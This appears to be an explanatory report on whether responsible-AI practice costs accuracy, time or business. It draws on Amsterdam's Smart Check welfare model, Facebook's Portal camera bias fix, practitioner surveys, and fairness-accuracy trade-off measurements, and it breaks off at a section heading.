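# Does ethical practice in AI development cost accuracy, time and business, and how do practitioners weigh the costs?

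## What is ethical practice in AI development, and what would it mean for it to cost something?

Ethical practice in AI development is work to make an AI system fair, private, explainable, safe or accountable beyond what its function requires. Industry usually calls both this work and the teams that do it "responsible AI". Practitioners are the people who build or manage AI systems at work, from engineers to executives. They often describe ethical practice as a trade-off, in which doing more of it lowers the accuracy, speed or revenue they can achieve. Their claims are hard to check, partly because people mean different things by "cost".

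Amsterdam's city government developed Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. In May 2022, before any live use, its analysts found that the first version wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one. The city could launch the model, hold it back, or change it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the team reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants with real errors in their files and more to Western applicants with such errors. This almost eliminated the gap, and in 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the new version. In that pilot, the model was biased against women and Dutch nationals instead, and it found problem cases no better than human caseworkers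 did. Project staff wanted about 12 more months, but the official in charge stopped the pilot. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

Facebook (2019) described an early test of Portal, a video-calling device whose camera follows the action in a room. Lade Obamehinti, who worked on the product's software quality, was telling a story with a lot of gestures when the camera zoomed in on her white, male colleague instead. She found that the training data under-represented some skin tones and gender presentations. The team gathered new data, changed the system, and found that it performed uniformly across those groups. Facebook gave no figures for the time or money this took.

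### What the work consists of

These two projects include most of the everyday work of ethical practice. Obamehinti's team collected more representative data. Amsterdam's analysts tested for bias by comparing the model's errors across groups, and they kept gender, nationality and postal codes out of the model, though this did not prevent the bias. They also chose a type of model whose predictions are easier to explain than those of a "black box". The City of Amsterdam documented the model's 15 data points and the bias analysis in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms.

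Amsterdam's data protection officer, Deloitte, and the Participation Council (a committee of benefit recipients and advocates) reviewed the city's project to evaluate welfare applicants with AI. The Participation Council got the city to drop some variables, including age, and then asked it to abandon the project. Refusing to use AI for a particular purpose is also ethical practice, and Amsterdam eventually did so. After the pilot, a policy adviser said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

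Protecting privacy often means doing without useful data. *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) gives the example of a system that can use speech alone or speech together with face data. In this example, adding face data raises accuracy by 10% but means handling more personally identifiable information, so a team that leaves it out gives up that gain.

Much of this activity grew out of disappointment with published principles. By mid-2019 companies, universities and governing bodies had published more than 80 guides to AI ethics, yet in 2020 there were still many news stories about questionable AI in health care, education, policing and recruitment. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, attribute this partly to weak compliance checks, but more to principles too abstract to help anyone designing a system. Researchers had meanwhile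 built tools to turn the principles into design steps. Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a Service*, judged almost all of these tools either too flexible, so that a company could pick whichever interpretation suited it, or too strict to fit different contexts. Teams also tended to treat them as a one-off formality, and hardly anyone had tested whether they changed anything. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies and found that in-house procedures began replacing improvised fairness checks from about 2023, though more than 120 of the studies still report that companies often prioritise other AI development work. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, question whether "failure to implement" is the right diagnosis. They interviewed 14 people working on AI systems against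 human trafficking and found that many held real ethical commitments, but that their institutions and professions shaped which concerns they recognised as ethical problems.

That last finding affects how costs are counted. A camera that ignores the person speaking is arguably just a bad camera, so one manager could record Obamehinti's repair as quality control while another records it under responsible AI. Only the second would count it as a cost of ethics. In principle, the phrase "beyond what its function requires" separates ethical work from quality control, but sensible people can disagree about which category the Portal repair belongs in.

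Surveys also use the term "pro-ethical design", but its meaning has drifted. The philosopher Luciano Floridi introduced it in a 2015 essay, *Tolerant Paternalism*, for design that changes only the information people have about their options, not the options themselves. A speed camera is pro-ethical in this sense because it gives a warning, and a driver in an emergency can still speed and accept the ticket. A speed bump slows every driver, including ambulance drivers, and Floridi classes it as "ethics by design", which builds the value into the thing itself. By the same logic, software that required developers to state which groups a data set leaves out before training a model would be pro-ethical, but software that blocked the training would not. The survey by Morley and colleagues asked practitioners about developing AI products "ethically" and reported the answers as views on pro-ethical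 design, so it used the term for ethical practice of any kind.

### What counts as a cost, and compared with what

An accuracy cost is a drop in how often the model gets things right. A time cost is a later release or engineering hours taken from other work. A business cost is money lost through missed sales or departing customers, or extra money spent. A practice can have one kind of cost without another. Portal's new data presumably took time to collect, but it made the camera work better. A manager in the interview study *Implementing AI Ethics* (2023) said that customers won't pay for ethical features they don't demand, so he isn't ready to build them. His objection is entirely about business, and would stand even if the features were quick to build and didn't affect accuracy.

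People also measure the cost of ethical practice against different alternatives, often without saying which. Suppose a lender spends two months and €200,000 fixing a loan model that treats one group badly.

- Compared with the same model released without the fix, the cost is two months, €200,000, and whatever happens to accuracy.
- Compared with a competitor that skips the work, the cost is the business the lender loses to it because of the delay and the expense. That could be a great deal or nothing, depending on whether a competitor is ready to launch and whether customers care about the difference.
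- Compared with a later failure, the fix may pay for itself. If the unfixed model had a 10% chance of causing a €3 million scandal, and the fix removes that risk, the lender avoids an expected loss of €300,000 and comes out €100,000 ahead.

All of these can be true of the same project. An engineer who complains about the two months and an executive who calls the work cheap insurance may agree on all the facts. Such failures do happen. In the Dutch child care benefits scandal, which Amsterdam's officials knew well, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud with the help of a risk-profiling algorithm, and the national government resigned in 2021.

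The costs described so far fall on the organisation doing the work, but others fall on people outside it. Investigators in Amsterdam can demand an applicant's bank records or visit unannounced, and a payment the applicant needs may be delayed in the meantime. Economists call such effects externalities, and they don't appear in the accounts of whoever built the model. The city's forecast for Smart Check included benefits of both kinds. It predicted that the city would save €2.4 million a year, and that up to 125 residents would be spared debt collection, a benefit that mostly falls outside the city's budget.

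### Measuring accuracy and fairness

"Less accurate" and "fairer" both need definitions before anyone can test whether one brings the other. Smart Check supplies real numbers. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains error rates for the original model, before reweighting. Scaling those rates to 1,000 applicants in each group gives these approximate counts:

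| Outcome | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and investigation was warranted | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, and it was not warranted | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, and it was not warranted | 393 | 226 |
| Not flagged, though it was warranted | 261 | 243 |

The standard measures all come out of this table, except the last, which needs several models to compare.

- Accuracy is the share of all cases the model gets right: 602 of 1,000 Dutch applicants (60%) and 580 of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants (58%).
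- Precision is the share of the people a model selects who truly belong in the selected group. Of 346 flagged Dutch applicants 209 did (60%), and of 531 flagged non-Dutch applicants 354 did (67%).
- Recall is the share of the people who truly belong in the selected group whom the model finds: 209 of 470 (44%) and 354 of 597 (59%).
- Demographic parity requires a model to select the same share of each group, or P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1) for every group a, where Ŷ = 1 means "selected" and A is the group. Smart Check flagged 35% of Dutch and 53% of non-Dutch applicants, so it fails.
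- Equalized odds requires the same true-positive rate (another name for recall) and the same false-positive rate in each group. Formally, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1, where Y is the true answer. Smart Check fails here as well: recall was 44% against 59%, and the model flagged 26% of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing to warrant it against 44% of the non-Dutch ones.
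- The Pareto frontier is the set of options in which one goal can improve only if another gets worse. Say model A is 90% accurate with a 10-point gap between groups, B is 88% accurate with a 4-point gap, and C is 87% accurate with a 6-point gap. A and B are on the frontier. C is not, because B beats it on both counts.

Accuracy was nearly equal for the two groups, so a team that checked only accuracy would have seen little wrong. Yet among applicants with clean files, those who were not Dutch were far more likely to face an investigation. But precision was lower for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on one of them was more often mistaken. The city chose a different measure, the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags (13.7% against 17.7%), because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

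The choice of fairness rule can determine in advance whether fairness reduces accuracy. In the table, 470 of the Dutch applicants and 597 of the non-Dutch ones warranted investigation. A perfect model would flag exactly those people and so violate demographic parity. Any model that flags equal numbers from the two groups must make at least 127 mistakes among the 2,000 applicants, which caps its accuracy at about 94%. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) makes the general point that demographic parity excludes a perfect model whenever the true answer is correlated with group membership. Equalized odds sets no such cap because, as *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) points out, a model that is always right satisfies it. Real models make mistakes, so equalized odds can still reduce accuracy in practice.

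A team using model C could improve both fairness and accuracy by switching to B, but a team already using B can improve one only by giving up some of the other. Practitioners who report that improving fairness lowers accuracy are assuming that their model is already on the frontier, and that assumption needs to be checked.

### What people say, what they do, and what researchers measure

Practitioners' statements are good evidence of what they believe and how they argue inside a company. A manager who says that bias testing slows his team down will probably resist doing more of it. His estimate of how many weeks the testing added is less reliable, because he rarely sees the same project run without it.

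Actions show what people will give up when they have to choose. Amsterdam abandoned years of work on Smart Check, which is stronger evidence of its priorities than any statement of principle. But a decision reflects what people expected to lose, and they may have been wrong. Motives are also mixed. The official who stopped Smart Check told the council that other parties would rightly have criticised him for defending a biased algorithm. The cases that reach the public also aren't a fair sample, since companies have good reason to publicise successes, as Facebook did when its repair worked.

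Only measurement can show how large a loss was, and the result applies to one model, tested on one dataset against labels that somebody assigned. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. In internal tests, the reweighted Smart Check was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, but this advantage disappeared in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports found a likely reason for part of the problem. Over half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of the real population, so the model's threshold for raising a flag was probably too low.

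Research on practitioners relies heavily on what they say. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and 28 used surveys. Three used contextual inquiry, which involves observing people at work, and two used controlled experiments.

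## What costs and benefits do AI teams report?

Practitioners seem to name benefits of ethical practice more readily than costs, at least in the survey that asked most directly about both. Morley and colleagues surveyed 54 practitioners online and interviewed six people in the UK. Fifteen of the survey respondents worked at start-ups, nine at large corporations, six at small or medium-sized companies and ten mainly in the public sector. Asked directly, 91% said designing AI products ethically was very important. They named better social impact most often as a benefit (46%), followed by consumer trust and satisfaction (43%). Public reputation, customer loyalty and product quality came next, and profit came last.

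The disadvantage respondents reported most often was extra cost, followed by slower innovation and drained resources. Fewer respondents reported weaker competitiveness or greater exposure to criticism. They reported worse product quality and fewer market opportunities least often, and these two are the survey's closest equivalents to losing accuracy and losing customers.

Seventeen of the 54 people (31%) named extra cost as a disadvantage. For a random sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval would be about 21% to 45%, but this sample wasn't random, so the true uncertainty is larger. Some people may also have skipped questions, since the types of organisation listed add up to only 40. If the other 14 also skipped the question on disadvantages, more than 40% of those who answered it named extra cost.

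Interviewees found it hard to justify the extra time and money for ethical practice when they could show no clear return. Data protection was an exception because the law requires it. One interviewee said that treating ethics as "something else to do" added too much to a team's workload, and suggested putting ethics questions into the project software that developers already use.

Many respondents, though, may have been thinking of data protection when they answered questions about ethics in general. When Morley and colleagues asked them which principles their companies claimed to follow, 41% picked privacy and security, while only 7% picked autonomy or solidarity.

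### Naming a cost is not the same as opposing the practice

Of the 17 people who named extra cost, 14 (82%) also thought that ethical design improved consumer trust and satisfaction, and 10 (59%) thought it improved customer loyalty. About 23 people in the whole sample named the trust benefit, so only about nine of the other 37 (24%) did. People who named extra cost were therefore more than three times as likely as the rest to name this benefit. They may have thought harder about the subject or just selected more options, but either way they don't seem to oppose ethical design.

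People can name a cost of an ethical practice and still support it because they think the gains outweigh the losses. Answers to a question about disadvantages don't show whether they think so, or how large they think the cost is. Someone who thinks bias testing takes an extra day and someone who thinks it doubles the budget would both tick "additional costs".

A respondent quoted in *Ethics in the Age of AI* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2023) likewise felt that human-centred values hold developers back a lot from reaching their potential, but still called putting people first the right way to do AI.

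Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, most of whom had experience building AI. They asked about "governance initiatives", meaning laws and standards such as the European Union's AI Act. A quarter of respondents said these had a negative impact on their work, 48% said they didn't, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. Only about 10% expected regulation to have a negative effect on the future of technology in their field, while 66.5% expected a positive one. If the quarter and the 10% are both shares of the whole sample, more than half of the people who said the rules hurt their work didn't expect regulation to hurt the future of technology in their field. One of them expected higher compliance costs and slower innovation at first, but more trust in the industry later.

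Profit was at the bottom of the list of benefits for the 17 as well, so most of them expected customers to trust the product more but did not expect the company to earn more. Social impact, the most common benefit in the full sample, falls largely on people outside the company. A manager who looks only at the company's accounts could therefore agree with nearly everything these respondents said and still refuse to fund ethical practice. Morley and colleagues add that competition makes it hard for any one company to bear the cost alone.

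### Longer schedules, lower accuracy and lost customers

Practitioners often name time and money as barriers. Pant and colleagues asked 100 practitioners an open question about the main challenges in building ethics into AI. They list 13 people who named cost and 13 who named a lack of time to apply ethical principles, though they describe each group as "most" participants. Seven people are on both lists, so 19 of the 100 raised at least one of these problems. Eight people said they lacked the time even to understand the principles, and two of them were not among the 19. Two more people are quoted about cost and time but are not on any list, which brings the total to 23. By comparison, 41 people named human bias.

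"We lack time for ethics" means that the schedule limits ethical work, which is a different claim from "ethics delays our releases." Only one of the quoted respondents clearly reported a delay, saying that some principles require work the software doesn't need in order to run, and that this extends development. None of the quoted answers includes an estimate of the delay in days or weeks.

Professional ethics staff mostly describe the first situation. Those interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) said that their concerns come second to launching products as fast as possible. One manager tried to keep up with product teams' launch dates but found that the teams sometimes kept them secret, which makes it hard to plan a review. Some product teams also made ethics decisions without consulting the specialists, who sometimes had to redo the work completely. Leaving the ethics team out therefore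 took up time too.

Claims about accuracy are harder to find. The clearest in Pant and colleagues' survey came from a respondent who imagined insurance data showing that people of a certain ethnicity are more likely to have an outcome that is bad for business. The respondent thought it counter-intuitive for programmers to ignore that pattern if it affects what they are trying to maximise. This is the standard argument that fairness discards useful information, but it comes from one respondent out of 100. Six others named poor training data as a barrier to ethical AI, and those quoted were worried that biased data would produce discriminatory models. For them, fixing the data would presumably make the model both fairer and better.

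Teams mostly describe losing customers as a fear, tied to decisions about product features. *Minimum Viable Ethics* reports that one product team refused to reduce a function that worried the ethics staff, because the team found it exciting and wanted to sell it. In a related case, the manager mentioned earlier wouldn't build ethical features that customers don't demand. Neither case shows how common this fear is, or whether any customer would have left.

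Khan, Akbar and colleagues (2022), in *AI Ethics*, gave 99 practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries a list of 15 challenges from an earlier literature review and asked whether they agreed with each. Thirty-seven practitioners and 19 lawmakers agreed with "business interest", and 40 practitioners and 23 lawmakers agreed with "extra constraints". The paper uses "extra constraints" to mean things like office politics, missing information and interference by management, rather than restrictions that ethics places on developers. The list had no item on lower accuracy, delays or lost customers, so the survey didn't measure how many people would have agreed with one.

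Baldwin and colleagues asked a more useful question, but only of requirements analysts, who write down what a system has to do. Of the 34 who answered, 20 said ethics requirements improved a project's outcome, 10 said they hindered it, three saw no effect and one preferred not to say. With so few answers, the share of all requirements analysts who would report a hindrance could easily be anywhere from 17% to 46%, even if the sample had been random. "Hinder" could also mean a late release, a weaker model or an annoyed client.

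The share of people who report a cost depends heavily on how the researchers asked:

| Study | Who answered | Type of question | Closest answer to "ethics has a cost" | How many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pant and colleagues | 100 practitioners | Open question about challenges | Cost | 13 listed (13%) |
| Baldwin and colleagues | 34 requirements analysts | Effect of ethics requirements on projects | Somewhat or significantly hinder | 10 (29%) |
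| Morley and colleagues | 54 practitioners | Disadvantages of ethical development | Additional costs | 17 (31%) |
| Khan and colleagues | 52 practitioners | Agreement with listed challenges | Business interest | 37 (71%) |

Open questions produce low numbers because people mention only what comes to mind, while lists of statements produce high ones because agreeing is easy. The 71% agreement on "business interest" is weaker evidence of a conflict between ethics and business than it looks, because the other 14 challenges on the list all got more agreement. The denominator is also uncertain, since Khan and colleagues' group sizes (52 practitioners and 29 lawmakers) add up to 81 people rather than 99. None of the four surveys reports how many practitioners think that ethical practice makes models less accurate or drives customers away.

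### More awareness, but still a low priority

Four surveys are a small part of the research. Deng and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew, then searched databases and followed citations until they found nothing new. This gave them 161 studies of people building AI in industry, published up to August 2025. The field grew from two papers in 2019 to 49 in 2024. The review leaves out studies that looked only at public-sector developers, so it would not include a project like Amsterdam's.

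AI practitioners have clearly become more aware of ethics. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers hadn't thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work until a researcher asked, and some believed their work raised no ethical issues. In more recent studies, even people without an ethics role can usually explain why the subject matters. The most convincing evidence comes from a researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Other comparisons are weaker. For example, a 2024 survey found more concern about fairness than a 2019 survey did, but it asked different people.

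In more than 120 studies, companies put other AI development ahead of ethical practice. This doesn't necessarily mean that ethical practice is expensive, since managers may neglect it because it costs too much, because it seems to bring no benefit, or because nobody is responsible for it. Deng and colleagues also make the narrower claim, citing six studies, that leaders push back when ethics work would cost money or delay a launch.

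The review also suggests that ethics checks often don't delay a product. In many studies, practitioners had to fit their checks into timelines and budgets set by model developers or product teams. When the launch date is fixed, a team that runs out of time does a shallower bias test and releases the product on schedule, which keeps the company's spending on ethics low.

Inexperience probably adds to the costs that people report. More than 120 studies found that practitioners lacked the training to do ethics work well. Many of those who tried fairness software struggled to tell its measures apart and said it was hard to learn. A team doing this work for the first time will presumably be slower than one that has done it on five products.

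None of these lists of disadvantages includes the strain on staff. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes emotional and moral fatigue among practitioners who keep raising fairness concerns in companies focused on speed and performance targets. Over time, some may stop raising them. Deng and colleagues also found many reports of burnout, which they attribute to small ethics teams whose members work beyond their formal roles. A company would notice this strain mainly when people quit. Half of the respondents to Morley and colleagues' survey said they would leave their job over serious ethical concerns, though fewer might actually do so.

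### How far the answers can be trusted

Most of these surveys sampled people who were easy to reach. Morley and colleagues used a snowball sample, spreading a link through social media and mailing lists. People who open a survey about AI ethics are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, which would push up the 91%. Morley and colleagues recruited their start-up interviewees through a programme run by Digital Catapult, a British organisation that supports technology companies. Digital Catapult also funded the lead author's work on the paper and employed three of her co-authors, so founders in the programme had some reason to sound enthusiastic.

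Paid panels avoid part of this problem, because people take part for the money rather than out of interest. Prolific, a website that pays people to answer research surveys, supplied 83 of Pant and colleagues' 100 respondents and 276 of Baldwin and colleagues' 414. But researchers can't easily check what anonymous respondents do for a living. In Pant and colleagues' survey, 71 of the 100 also reported two years of AI experience or less, so they may never have worked on a product from start to finish.

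The recruitment method may have affected how many people named cost. Pant and colleagues collected 17 responses through social media before turning to Prolific. Of the 13 people listed as naming cost, eight have participant numbers between 1 and 17. If the numbers follow the order of reply, which is a guess, nearly half of the volunteers named cost, compared with 6% of the paid respondents. A gap that large would mean that the overall figure of 13% reflects the mix of respondents more than the views of practitioners in general.

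Participants may also want to give a good answer, and few people will tell a researcher that ethics doesn't matter. Morley and colleagues admit that some participants may have misunderstood the questions and may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This probably inflates the reported benefits. It could push reported costs either way. Some people will keep quiet because complaining about cost may feel a little shameful, but "we couldn't afford it" is also a respectable excuse for not having done the work. Anonymity helps a bit. One AI researcher told Baldwin and colleagues that they lie in the ethics statements of their papers, repeating the same two sentences about the work posing no risk. Researchers who only asked in a survey whether this person writes ethics statements would have counted them as a responsible practitioner.

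The samples are also heavily Western. Only 16 of the 411 people who gave Baldwin and colleagues a location were in Asia, and only nine of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review included participants from there. Khan and colleagues did write a Chinese version of their survey to reach China's AI industry. The few studies of Asian practitioners found many who were enthusiastic about technical progress and played down ethics, often in companies that put innovation first. The share calling ethics very important might well be lower if the samples included more of them. A small study spread across many countries doesn't solve the problem, because it includes too few people from each. Boufaied and Nguyen (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people across 23 countries.

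A larger and better-chosen sample would still leave the size of the cost unknown, because developers rarely see the same project run without the ethics work. Researchers could check developers' estimates by giving similar teams the same product to build, requiring half of them to do the fairness work, and comparing release dates and error rates. Hardly any of the 161 studies ran a controlled experiment.

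## Does making a model fairer make it less accurate?

Making a model fairer can make it less accurate. In published tests, the loss in accuracy has ranged from nothing to 21 percentage points, and some changes have made models both fairer and more accurate. One respondent in Pant and colleagues' survey found it odd to ignore a pattern that helps a model predict. The respondent had a point, because a fairness rule can't raise the best score a team could reach with the same data and measure of accuracy.

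### The theoretical case

A fairness rule limits which models developers can choose, so the best model that obeys the rule can't be more accurate than the best model overall. If the most accurate model already obeys the rule, the rule doesn't reduce accuracy. Otherwise, the best achievable accuracy usually falls.

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, define a trade-off formally. Let H be the set of models a team could build, A(h) the accuracy of a model h, and B(h) its unfairness, such as the gap between two groups' selection rates. There is a trade-off if, for some limit b lower than the greatest possible unfairness,

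sup{A(h) : h ∈ H, B(h) ≤ b} < sup{A(h) : h ∈ H}

where "sup" is the highest value that the models can reach or get arbitrarily close to. The left side is the best accuracy with the fairness limit, and the right side is the best accuracy without it.

Under this definition, a loss of 0.01 points counts as a trade-off just as a loss of 20 points does. The definition also compares the best possible models, while most teams' models fall short of the best. And if a team collects better data, H changes, so the best fair model in the new set may be more accurate than the best unfair model in the old one.

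Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the part of the accuracy loss that no model could avoid. Suppose the data give each person a probability η of truly belonging among those selected. The most accurate model selects everyone whose η is at least 1/2. Under demographic parity, which limits the gap between two groups' selection rates, the most accurate model raises this cut-off to 1/2 + λ/(2π₁) for one group and lowers it to 1/2 − λ/(2π₀) for the other. Here π₁ and π₀ are the groups' shares of the population, and λ is an adjustment that grows as the permitted gap shrinks.

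Selecting someone with η = 0.48 instead of rejecting them raises the chance of a mistake only from 48% to 52%, but selecting someone with η = 0.2 raises it from 20% to 80%. The best model starts with the changes that add the least error, so closing the first half of a gap usually reduces accuracy less than closing the second half.

### A worked example

For example, a programme might have room for 100 people, while groups A and B each contain 100 people in need. The programme ranks everyone by a model's score and applies one cut-off, which selects 70 people from A (49 of them in need) and 30 from B (21 in need). Precision is 70% in both groups, but recall is 49% in A and 21% in B. To equalise recall, the programme can raise the cut-off for A and lower it for B, which moves places from A to B.

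Suppose 25 places move from group A to group B. If 60% of the places taken from A had gone to people in need, and 52% of B's next candidates are in need, then 15 people in need in A lose a place and 13 in B gain one. Each group ends up with 34 people in need who have places, and precision falls from 70% to 68%.

If B's next candidates have a hit rate of only 20%, each move narrows the gap by less, so parity takes 35 moves. A loses 21 people in need and B gains seven, which leaves 28 in each group and lowers precision to 56%.

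| | Selected from A (in need) | Selected from B (in need) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 70 (49) | 30 (21) | 70% |
| Equal recall, B's next candidates at 52% | 45 (34) | 55 (34) | 68% |
| Equal recall, B's next candidates at 20% | 35 (28) | 65 (28) | 56% |

If a is the hit rate of the places given up and b is the hit rate of the new ones, achieving parity means moving 28/(a + b) places and reaching 28(a − b)/(a + b) fewer people in need. The loss therefore depends on how good the next candidates are compared with the people they replace. A very low b suggests that the model can't identify who in group B needs help, and better information about that group might do more good than a new cut-off. If the model underrates people in group B, b could be higher than a, and moving places would then raise precision.

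### Four public programmes

In practice the next candidates are sometimes nearly as good. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested separate cut-offs for each group in four settings where there wasn't enough help for everyone:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of going back to jail. The researchers compared recall by race.
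- San Jose, California, couldn't inspect all of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties each year, and wanted to find the ones with serious safety violations. The groups were richer and poorer neighbourhoods.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in the state of San Salvador who were most likely to drop out. The groups were students who were old for their grade and everyone else.
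- DonorsChoose, a website where teachers raise money for classroom supplies, had published data on its projects. The researchers imagined a scheme to help 1,000 projects at risk of going unfunded, and compared poorer schools with others.

Recall gaps initially ranged from 50% higher recall for white people in Johnson County to a disparity of as much as 250% in El Salvador. Separate cut-offs substantially reduced the gaps, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point in any of the four settings. The researchers set the cut-offs on one period's data and tested them on a later period, so the cut-offs weren't fitted to the test data. A one-point change can matter, since it amounts to 100 students when there are 10,000 places, but these changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

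Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two reasons why the fairness adjustment reduced precision so little. When a programme can select only a few people, its cut-off is high, and there are plenty of people in need just below it. In terms of the worked example, b is close to a. They also suspect that precision would fall more if the model were much worse at predicting for one group. They expect larger losses where resources are less scarce, though when they varied the number of places in the Johnson County programme, precision stayed about the same with and without the adjustment.

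All four programmes offer help or protection, and the researchers defined fairness as equal recall, so the results might not apply to a fraud detector, where people would rather not be selected. Separate cut-offs also may not be legal everywhere. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, note that people commonly interpret the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as forbidding lenders to use different models for different groups. A lender that reads the law this way would probably have to rule out separate cut-offs too, and look for a fix that might reduce accuracy more.

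### The same fairness gain at very different costs

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one method from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn to eight prediction tasks. The method adjusts the cut-offs for each group without changing the trained model. In one task, predicting which law students would pass the bar exam, Narla tried it on three common types of model. It cut the gap in selection rates by 96–97% for all three, but accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points for gradient boosting, 14.8 for logistic regression and only 1.0 for a random forest. A test on gradient boosting alone would have missed how much the loss depended on the type of model.

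Some of the 16 points probably had nothing to do with fairness. The original models used a standard cut-off, while the Fairlearn method looked for cut-offs with the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on students who passed and its accuracy on students who failed. If 90% of students pass, a model that predicts a pass for everyone has 90% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. Aiming for balanced accuracy can therefore lower ordinary accuracy even without a fairness rule. Narla didn't test cut-offs chosen for balanced accuracy alone, so the two effects can't be separated.

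The same problem affects the lending results. Before the adjustment, gradient boosting predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest-income quarter of borrowers as for the highest. Afterwards the rates were almost equal, but only because the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%. Only about 20% of borrowers default, so at least half of the people it flagged would have repaid. Reporting only the ratio between the groups would have made the adjustment look successful.

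The loss of accuracy also varied between tasks. It was 0.035 or less on criminal justice and income data, and between 0.071 and 0.133 on health survey data. In a small dataset of maths students, a random forest lost 0.076 in accuracy while its selection gap *grew* from 0.235 to 0.363. This happened because the method chose its cut-offs on the same records that the model had trained on, which random forests fit almost perfectly. Other teams could easily make the same mistake. When Narla chose the cut-offs on separate records, the gap fell to 0.007.

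Fairness rules can also widen a gap that was already small. On farm loans, the method raised gradient boosting's gap from 0.009 to 0.031. A team should measure the gap before trying to reduce it. Narla's sample is effectively smaller than eight tasks, since two used the same law school data and a change in accuracy was reported for only five.

### Rules that do cost accuracy

Demographic parity rules out a perfect model when the groups' base rates differ, meaning that the true answer is "yes" more often in one group than in the other. Dai and Xiao cite a general result by Zhao and Gordon that the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

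Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |P(Y = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y = 1 | A = 1)|

For example, the formula gives Amsterdam's Smart Check an accuracy ceiling of 94%, but the real Smart Check was right only about 59% of the time. The formula is therefore little help in predicting how much accuracy a mediocre model would lose by meeting parity.

Measurements suggest that enforcing one fairness rule can reduce accuracy only slightly, even when base rates differ. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, tested several methods on two datasets that fairness researchers often use, COMPAS (records of criminal defendants) and ACSIncome (US Census data for predicting income). Requiring approximate demographic parity lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on each dataset, and reduced the gap in selection rates from 28 points to six on COMPAS and from 25 to six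 on ACSIncome.

But the precision gap got worse, growing from seven points to 15 on COMPAS and from 23 to 35 on ACSIncome. A team might then want a rule against that too, and additional rules are where costs rise quickly. Jiang and Dobriban also asked for equal selection rates, recall, false-positive rates and precision all at once, allowing a gap of about five points on each:

| | Accuracy on COMPAS | Accuracy on ACSIncome |
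|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 68% | 79% |
| Approximate demographic parity only | 67% | 78% |
| All four rules, Jiang and Dobriban's method | 61% | 69% |
| All four rules, best possible adjustment | 62% | 69% |

The last row comes from an "oracle" that chooses its adjustments after seeing the correct answers. It still loses six points on COMPAS and ten on ACSIncome, so a better way of adjusting these models wouldn't have avoided most of the loss, though a better underlying model might have.

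The four rules are expensive together because they conflict. A formula from Chouldechova links a group's false-positive rate (FPR) to its base rate p, precision and recall:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

Suppose a model has 80% precision and 60% recall in both groups, but the base rate is 50% in one and 25% in the other. The false-positive rates must then be 15% and 5%. To bring these rates closer together, the team has to give up equal precision or equal recall, or make the model worse. Jiang and Dobriban's method makes the model somewhat worse by mixing random decisions into its predictions until the groups' error rates are close enough.

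Their largest loss came from a different combination on ACSIncome. They required approximately equal recall, precision and false omission rates (the share of unselected people who should have been selected). Accuracy dropped from 78% to 57%, even though they allowed gaps of up to ten points.

The evidence is mixed on which single fairness rule reduces accuracy least. Dai and Xiao argue that rules about selection rates tend to reduce accuracy, while rules about error rates often reduce it little or not at all. That is a reasonable starting guess, but in Jiang and Dobriban's tests, a method aimed at equalized odds lost the same one point of accuracy as the method aimed at demographic parity. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) reports that more fairness generally meant less accuracy on four standard datasets, and that no fairness measure consistently had the smallest loss.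 The loss depended on how far the ordinary model started from the fairness target.

### Better data can improve both

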